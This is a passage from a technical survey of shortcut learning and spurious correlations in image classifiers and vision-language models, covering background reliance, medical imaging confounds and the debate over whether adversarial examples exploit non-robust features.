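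The amount of data can also affect whether simplicity favours the background. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where the best rule has the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose "water means waterbird" takes 100 bits to write down and is right 95% of the time, while a perfect rule about bird shapes takes 1,100 bits. Recording the exceptions to the water rule takes about 0.29 bits per picture, so the shape rule has the shorter total description after about 3,500 pictures. If the correlation is perfect, there are no exceptions to record, and the water rule stays shorter however many pictures there are.

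More data can also increase a classifier's reliance on a false cue. If the cue is complex but predictive, the longer description it requires is justified only when the dataset is large enough. Marty and colleagues found that the features used by neural networks changed with the amount of data as the theory predicts, though on a partly artificial benchmark.

### Large and conspicuous cues

Grass usually takes up more of a picture than the cow does, though it is not obviously simpler. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data in which they could vary the two separately, for example by amplifying one feature. Because a sensible classifier should make some use of any informative feature, they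 compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data.

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied on it too much even if it was the worse predictor. In one setting, the amplified feature was 64 times as strong in the input and predicted 85% of the labels, while the other feature predicted 90%. Deeper networks showed more of this excess reliance, and linear models showed relatively little.

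In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. On the Waterbirds dataset, they raised accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds by enlarging the birds, blanking out patches of the background or removing its colour. None of these changes affects how well the background predicts the label, so its predictiveness cannot be the only reason the network relies on it.

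The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experiments. It uses the neural tangent kernel and further approximations to show that a two-layer network with nonlinear (ReLU) units is biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features, while a linear network is not. But the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a false cue's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased.

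### When the object alone fits the data

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that training can rely on the background even when the object predicts the label better and is just as easy to use, so that simplicity and size give the background no advantage. In the paper's "easy-to-learn" tasks, the causal feature (the object) completely determines the label, its distribution never changes, and a linear classifier can use it without error. The background takes only two values, matches the label only some of the time, and is independent of the object's details within each class.

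In the simplest such task, shape and background are each +1 or −1, shape always equals the label, and background usually does. Let $w$ be the classifier's weight on shape and $v$ its weight on background. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This requires $w+v\ge1$ for examples whose background matches the label and $w-v\ge1$ for mismatched examples. The smallest solution is $w=1$, $v=0$, so the background gets no weight even if only 1% of the examples are mismatched.

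Real classifiers do worse than this, and Nagarajan and colleagues trace the difference to two properties of the data.

**Geometric skew.** Some real animals are harder to recognise than others. A larger dataset includes more of these hard cases, so the classifier needs larger weights to give every picture a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth in the weights in two image collections but did not explain it. The mismatched pictures are few, so they include fewer hard cases.

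Suppose the hardest matching picture has a shape measurement of only 0.2 in favour of its label, while the hardest mismatched picture has 1. With shape alone, the classifier needs $w=5$. If it can also use the background, the conditions are

$$0.2\,w+v\ge1,\qquad w-v\ge1$$

and the smallest solution is $w=5/3$, $v=2/3$. The length of the weight vector falls from 5 to about 1.8, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the background. Now put the opposite scenery behind the hardest matching picture. Its margin becomes 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which is an error. A classifier that used only shape would have got it right.

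Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the length of the shape weights needed for the mismatched examples alone, divided by the length needed for all examples. Then

$$1-2\sqrt r\ \le\ v\ \le\ \frac1r-1$$

In the example $r$ is 0.2, so the bounds, 0.11 and 4, are loose. But as the mismatched group shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1, and a value of 1 is enough for a change of background to cancel the whole margin. A large neural network can do something similar by using the background for most pictures and memorising the few exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives this as a reason very large models can be especially prone to false cues.

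**Statistical skew.** The other problem is that training stops long before it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. If 95% of the examples match in the earlier task, where the ideal solution is $w=1$, $v=0$, the first step raises $v$ by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for every 1 that it adds to $w$, because all examples start with equal influence. The mismatched examples then have smaller margins and so more influence than the matching ones, but every example's influence shrinks as training continues. With exponential loss, which is similar to logistic loss, $v$ settles at $\tfrac12\ln(0.95/0.05)$, about 1.5, while $w$ keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The ratio $v/w$ therefore approaches zero, but halving it requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

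In this task, $w$ stays larger than $v$, so swapping the backgrounds alone causes no mistakes. The classifier fails if, at test time, the background also becomes more intense or the shape becomes fainter.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image in a collection, one with a matching cue and one with a mismatched cue. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change which weights are needed to fit the data, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on this set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the original, balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

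Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers on easy tasks do not rely on the background when neither skew is present. They do not extend this result to deep networks on real images, where they expect further causes, and they conclude that no single mechanism accounts for the failures.

### Learned but underweighted

A network that relies on the background has often learned the object quite well. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. With the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey. With a 100% correlation, meaning the training data had no waterbirds on land, it was 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey.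 A network trained only on birds against grey did hardly better on grey, at 95.5%.

The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer adds these up with weights. If the features already describe the bird, it may be enough to change the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting:

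1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every combination of class and background is equally common.

They average the new weights over ten such balanced sets and add a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Besides Waterbirds, they tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the pictures show blond men. They also used MNLI sentence pairs, where negation words are the false cue, and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of identity groups correlate with toxicity.

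| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, standard training | Average, new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because the spurious cue does help on data with the same group proportions as the training set. The gains for the worst group are large for a procedure that changes only the last layer.

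The network in the Waterbirds experiment had previously trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could predict the class of the lower picture from the network's features almost as accurately as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the original networks got every image wrong in their worst group. A new linear classifier could still recover the class of the lower picture from their features if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

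The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Shah and colleagues used a perfect correlation and looked only at the network's final outputs. A few counterexamples in the training data seem to be enough for the network to learn the causal feature, but not enough for it to weight that feature more heavily than the spurious one. Likewise, in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, the true rule remains suppressed if exceptions become vanishingly rare and probably emerges otherwise.

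However, being able to read a feature from a network does not prove that the network learned it for that purpose. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* reports signs that features learned for digits also classify photographs better than random features do.

Later work has narrowed the claim in the paper's title. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the procedure on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

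Other researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images seemed as biased as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining gave large gains when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but no improvement when the balance was really the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that unseen images help by giving the last layer a less distorted representation of the classes.

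The improvements that seemed to need no background labels came from methods that balance the groups indirectly. For example, cutting the landbirds in the Waterbirds training set down to the number of waterbirds raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the set, without using background labels. Retraining the last layer is therefore mainly a way to use better-balanced data with little compute.

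## Failures caused by changing the background or context

A classifier that relies too heavily on the background fails when the background changes. The change can be accidental, as when a cow wanders onto a beach or a hospital installs a classifier developed at another hospital. An attacker can also cause it deliberately by choosing where the object appears. Neither case involves tampering with the training data, and the change to the input is plainly visible.

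Accidents and opponents call for different measurements. Let $f(o,b)$ be the classifier's answer for an object $o$ with label $y$ in front of a background $b$. In an accident, the background comes from some new distribution $Q$. An opponent searches a whole collection $B$ for a background that works. The two error rates are

$$\text{accident: }\ \Pr_{o,\;b\sim Q}\big[f(o,b)\neq y\big]\qquad\quad \text{opponent: }\ \Pr_{o}\big[f(o,b)\neq y\ \text{for some } b\in B\big]$$

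Suppose each background causes an error for 1% of objects, independently of the others. The error rate on a randomly chosen background is then 1%, but an opponent who can choose from 300 backgrounds can cause an error for 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of objects. In practice the errors aren't independent, since an easily recognised object is classified correctly on most backgrounds, but the opponent's success rate can still be far higher than the random error rate.

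### Moving objects to other backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured both kinds of failure on photographs from ImageNet. They built ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. To remove an object, they cut out the rectangle that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around it and filled the hole with repeated strips of the surrounding background. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing regions, because such a network might fill a gap on a flower with an insect. To change an object's background, they extracted the object with GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an object's outline, and pasted it onto the background of another photograph.

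The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, after training on three versions of the data. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on a larger set with the same classes | Trained on objects with random backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
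| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 43.6% | 14.6% |

Pasting an object onto a new background lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, because it leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. A fair test therefore compares accuracy on pasted backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on pasted backgrounds from a random class. The gap is 20 points for the network trained on ImageNet-9 and 14 points for the one trained on the larger set. It disappears for the network trained on random backgrounds, but that network scores 13 points lower on ordinary photographs than the one trained on ImageNet-9.

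Xiao and colleagues also found that, for about 35% of the test images, the network trained on ImageNet-9 classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. Some of these failures probably come from the pasting, which lowered accuracy by 12 points even when the new background matched. In only 3% of the images did the original background cause the network to misclassify an object that it recognised elsewhere. The background mostly helps in familiar photographs, which is why an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the network's dependence on it.

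Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, added noise to either the object or the background of an image and found that models are on average more sensitive to noise on the object. On some images, though, noise on the background did far more damage, even to highly accurate models.

Backgrounds can also be more or less wrong. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how accuracy changes as object and scenery grow less related. The last layer of a classifier has one list of weights $u_i$ for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is

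$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

averaged over ten networks after putting them on a common scale. The team pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily with distance, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for the particular object and background.

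The distance comes from classifiers, so the decline in accuracy could be an artifact of how distance is measured. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline with distances from independently trained image models, but the curves had different shapes when distances came from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. The decline therefore follows visual similarity as classifiers represent it, which may differ from a person's sense of what belongs together. For some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance.

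Part of the failure occurs late in the network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines their information into one answer. In some of the errors, the final answer was wrong even though many patches indicated the correct object. For the main transformer in the study, the correct class was still among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that networks often learn the object well but give it too little weight.

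### The worst background

Xiao and colleagues found that, for 87.5% of the objects in ImageNet-9, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. The published version of *Noise or Signal* (2021) gives the figure as 88%. A random background caused errors on 24% of the objects when the network had trained on the larger training set.

A few backgrounds caused much of the error. The network classified 52% of non-insect objects as insects when they appeared on the most effective insect background, and it misclassified 67% of non-insect objects on at least one insect background. Such a background works much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. An attacker can find one with enough attempts, without access to the network's parameters.

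The 87.5% figure counts only errors in which the network predicts the background's class, so the share of objects misclassified on at least one background must be at least as high. However, all of these images are composites, so the figure applies to an attacker who can put any object in front of any background, which an attacker in the physical world can't always do.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

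The best-documented medical case involves a misleading context that nobody chose. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on new patients from those two systems and on the Indiana images.

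AUC measures the network's performance as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new patients from the two hospital systems it was trained on, Mount Sinai and NIH, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when calculated separately for each training system, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

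The combined score is so much higher because the hospital itself predicts pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Consider all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. A rule that ranks images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, gets 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of these pairs right. Another 25% are ties because both images come from the same hospital. Ties count half, which brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

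The causal graph is marker ← hospital → pneumonia label. The marker is a metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, and its appearance differs between hospitals. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai, and the token strongly influenced its answers. Covering the token would not be enough to hide the hospital, because when NIH images were divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

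Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used a patient's hospital system to make its predictions. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two systems. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each system varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
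| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital revealed about the label, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, while its scores in Indiana were lower than with balanced data. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but it doesn't show which marks the network relied on, because the maps that highlight the token come from a separate network trained to identify hospitals. The Indiana scores are also imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

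Testing at another hospital can't reveal every false cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. The tube is an effect of the condition, and the association may hold in every hospital. The network could then score well at all of them and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### Changes that have consequences

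Pasting an object onto a new background changes only the background, but in practice changing one feature often changes others. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by features such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Someone with a monthly income of 4,000 and debt payments of 2,000 has a ratio of 50%. If the income rises to 5,000 and the payments stay the same, the ratio falls to 40%, so an attack that changes only the income produces an inconsistent record.

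A causal graph tells an attacker which other variables will change, and also which ones are worth altering. The attack must leave the correct answer as it is, which rules out the label and its causes. Two kinds of informative variables remain: effects of the label, and other causes of those effects, called co-parents. Cai and colleagues show the difference in a linear model:

$$y=a\,x_1+u_y,\qquad x_2=b\,x_3+c\,y+u_2$$

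Here $x_1$ is a cause of the label $y$, $x_2$ is an effect of it and $x_3$ is a co-parent, while $u_y$ and $u_2$ are independent noise. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1 and both noise terms have variance 1, standard training on plenty of data gives the prediction

$$\hat y=0.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2-0.5\,x_3$$

An attacker who raises the effect $x_2$ by 2 raises the prediction by 1, although $y$ has not changed. Raising the co-parent $x_3$ by 2 also raises $x_2$ by 2, but the prediction stays the same (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0) because the predictor has learned to subtract the influence of $x_3$ on $x_2$. If someone edits $x_3$ in a file without updating $x_2$, the prediction falls by 1, but the data no longer follow the process that generated them. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that intervening on an effect of the label changes $P(y\mid x)$, while intervening on a co-parent that isn't itself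 an effect does not.

The loan example doesn't fit this scheme well. Income plausibly helps people repay, so a higher income may make approval the correct answer, in which case there is no attack. Cai and colleagues use the example only as motivation.

Cai and colleagues tested the idea on simulated pictures of a pendulum and its shadow, where the classifier has to determine the pendulum's angle. The shadow depends on both that angle and the light's position, so the light is a co-parent. To alter a picture, their program infers the details specific to that picture, sets the chosen variable to a new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Random changes to the shadow's length caused errors in 84% of attempts against a ResNet-50, without using any information from the network. Changes to the light, with the shadow recalculated to match, still caused errors in 58%, though the theory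 gives no reason to expect many errors. Cai and colleagues suspect that flaws in the generated pictures are responsible. If so, the same flaws probably caused some of the errors in the shadow test. In artificial numerical data, which needed no image generator, changing the co-parent had no effect, as predicted.

An attacker needs to know the causal graph to use this method. The available graph for photographs of faces was incomplete. Cai and colleagues suggest this is why their attack did worse on those photographs than attacks that alter pixels directly, at least when the attacker had full access to the network.

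### Vision-language models

The classifiers discussed so far learned from images with a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models learn from large, varied collections of images and text, and many can answer questions about a picture. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for accidental associations that this variety had not averaged out.

1. They gave GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and collected its 11,225 errors.
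2. GPT-4o itself flagged 1,717 errors as possible results of a spurious correlation, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.
3. For each accepted error, an image generator produced ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for both sets.
4. The team kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases.

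In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine and the question is about the weather. In another, a model answers that someone walking with ski poles is skiing.

The team then tested 15 models on the 124 original questions. Scores ranged from 15.3% to 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. The low scores are partly due to how Yang and colleagues chose the questions, because a test made from one model's errors will be hard for that model and any other that makes similar mistakes. The generated pictures with the cue are a somewhat fairer test, and scores on them ranged from 23.4% to 51.5%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure the best models of late 2026.

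Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% by prompting it to describe potentially misleading features and then answer without relying on them. Further training helped more. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on generated pictures for some of the cues, its accuracy on other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to use the whole scene. It may also have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would help on this test and hurt on ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both the gain and the loss.

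### Searching for unknown cues

SpuriVerse starts from known errors, which requires questions with correct answers. An image search for "person" has no answer key. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for associations in such searches by comparing the top results with the whole collection. One program writes a caption for every image, and another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions and merges synonyms. For each resulting item $e$, such as "smiling", the score is

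$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ and $p_{\text{all}}$ are the shares of captions that mention $e$ among the top results and in the whole collection. A positive score means that the search model favours images with $e$.

The captioning program may be biased too. Suppose it mentions a smile in a fraction $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain one and a fraction $\beta$ of those that don't. The expected measured difference is then $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14. The bias changes the size of the difference but not its sign, as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This assumes that both rates are the same among the top results as elsewhere. If close-ups rank higher and the captioner detects smiles more easily in them, the method could show an association that doesn't exist.

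In a search for "person" on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the AIMv2 model favoured pictures whose captions described Asian women (by 18.7 points), Asian men (16.9) and smiling people (12.3). Other models produced different associations for the same search. Parent and colleagues checked 15 of the associations in a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same sign. Across four datasets, 16 items per search were enough to predict which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUC of 0.93.

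The test of SPELUNKA on Waterbirds is less convincing. The method extracted frequent words such as "water" and "forest" from the captions, which shows that the captions mention the scenery, but not that the method detected the link between scenery and bird type. SPELUNKA also can't distinguish harmful associations from legitimate ones, so a person has to judge each result.

### Whether more data removes the problem

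*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models that match images with text descriptions. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The study used ImageNet, the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, where gender is the false cue, and UrbanCars, which shows city or country cars with two false cues. These are a city or country background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

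The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet, but size barely predicted how well they resisted two false cues at once. Larger models tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size changed. Accuracy on ImageNet rose in 25 of them. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 and fell in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. This is stronger evidence that increasing size does not reliably help than that it does harm.

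The evidence on training data is more encouraging but mixed. Models trained on one carefully selected collection of about two billion examples averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data. Random guessing between two classes would score 50%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to selection, but the two averages cover different kinds of models. In another comparison, models trained on a billion examples from one source averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars whether or not the examples were filtered, though on CelebA the filtered data led by 81.1% to 52.7%. For the unfiltered source, the UrbanCars average rose from 21.2% with 13 million examples to 62.0% with a billion, but was 60.8% with 12.8 billion.

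Xiao and colleagues found even less benefit from adding training data alone. They used a dataset related to ImageNet-9 and varied its size from a quarter of ImageNet-9's to four times as large. More data improved accuracy, but the accuracy gap between images with matching and random backgrounds stayed almost the same. The gap was smaller for networks trained on all of ImageNet (6 to 14 points) than for those trained on the nine classes (13 to 22 points). Neither the amount of data nor the finer division into classes explained most of that difference.

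More variety in the training data can even introduce a false cue. If every image comes from one hospital, its origin can't help a classifier predict pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues added a second hospital with a very different rate of pneumonia, an image's origin became informative. When the two hospitals had equal rates, a network trained on their images did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. Variety helps if it makes the cue independent of the label, as random backgrounds did for ImageNet-9, but adding sources doesn't guarantee that.

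Even the best of the 194 models misclassified 13.6% of the images in its worst group on UrbanCars, which has only eight combinations of car, background and object. An attacker who can choose from thousands of real scenes can try many more combinations, including some that are rare in any dataset.

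## Whether imperceptible adversarial examples exploit spurious correlations

Anyone can see that a cow is standing on a beach. An adversarial perturbation is too small to see. It leaves both the cow and the grass in place, and yet the classifier's answer changes. Several research teams argue that the two failures have the same source. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary training data contain faint patterns that predict the label, and a small perturbation can reverse them.
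2. Standard training makes classifiers rely on these patterns.
3. Adversarial perturbations work by reversing the patterns.
4. The patterns predict the label only through a spurious correlation, as grass does.

Experiments give good evidence that such patterns exist and that classifiers use them. But some attacks work without them, and the comparison with grass rests mainly on causal graphs that researchers drew by hand.

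### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature $f$, one that correlates with the label $y$, robust if some of the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

If the left side is negative, the feature is useful but non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

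Suppose a program takes two measurements from each picture. The animal's outline averages +1 for cows and −1 for other animals, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint texture averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each measurement alone identifies 97.7% of the animals, because the averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint. If the two vary independently, the most accurate rule weights each by its average divided by its variance:

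$$\text{score}=4\times\text{outline}+200\times\text{texture}$$

This rule is right 99.8% of the time. A typical cow scores 4 + 4 = 8. Lowering the texture by 0.05 subtracts 10, so the rule no longer classifies it as a cow, while the same change to the outline subtracts only 0.2.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this model and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Under the attacker's budget, a change of 0.05 is equally small in any feature, but the classifier measures changes against the natural variation in the data, where 0.05 is five standard deviations of texture. Adversarial training blends the two measures, so the classifier gives less weight to texture even though it is informative.

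### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the faint patterns match the labels:

1. They trained a standard classifier on ordinary images.
2. They chose a target class for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat.
3. They perturbed the image slightly to make the classifier answer with the target class, and changed the label to match.
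4. They trained a new classifier on the result and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

To a person, the new training set simply looks mislabelled. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

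The last row is stronger evidence, even though its numbers are lower. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would call every real cat a dog and score close to zero, and guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a faint dog pattern from the perturbed cats and found the same pattern in real dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding each training image so that it kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on these images produced a classifier that resisted attacks fairly well. When they rebuilt the images from a standard network's features instead, the resulting classifier did well on clean images but had almost no resistance to attacks.

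Shared features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The better a design then did on the ordinary test set, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled standard networks of that design.

The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that these features are not specific to one training set, since they also predict labels in new images. People don't recognise them, perhaps because human eyesight is less acute.

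### Other explanations for the result

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the work. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the mislabelled-image experiment, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

The perturbations might also contain weak traces of visible features. With random targets, a cat's shape is uncorrelated with its new label, so a classifier could learn from even a slight dog-like change to the shape. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. On CIFAR-10, it reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, well above guessing, but only 6.8% with the fixed rule. Traces of visible features therefore explain part of the random-target result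 and apparently none of the fixed-rule result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a similar effect occurs without any perturbation. He trained a network briefly, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace's explanation is that the mistakes transmit what the first network had learned.

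Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, but argue that it supports their view. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. The second network has learned a useful feature from the first, in this case a visible background.

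A more recent objection concerns how useful the faint patterns really are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used image sets built to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on them both with labels and by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, for example by removing noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the ratios were:

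| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With labels | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive learning (matching altered copies of an image) | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion (removing noise) | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That fits the comparison with grass, but a simpler explanation is that a method that learns to restore images gains little from learning a pattern that hardly affects the image, whether or not the pattern belongs to the animal.

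They also found that training on the "robust" images gave only limited resistance to AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. This weakens the claim that removing features from the data is enough to produce a robust classifier.

### Vulnerability without a false cue

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network without using any feature that other networks share. The usual attack takes small steps that lower the target network's loss on the wrong class. Nakkiran added a second goal, that ten other networks should continue to give the right answer:

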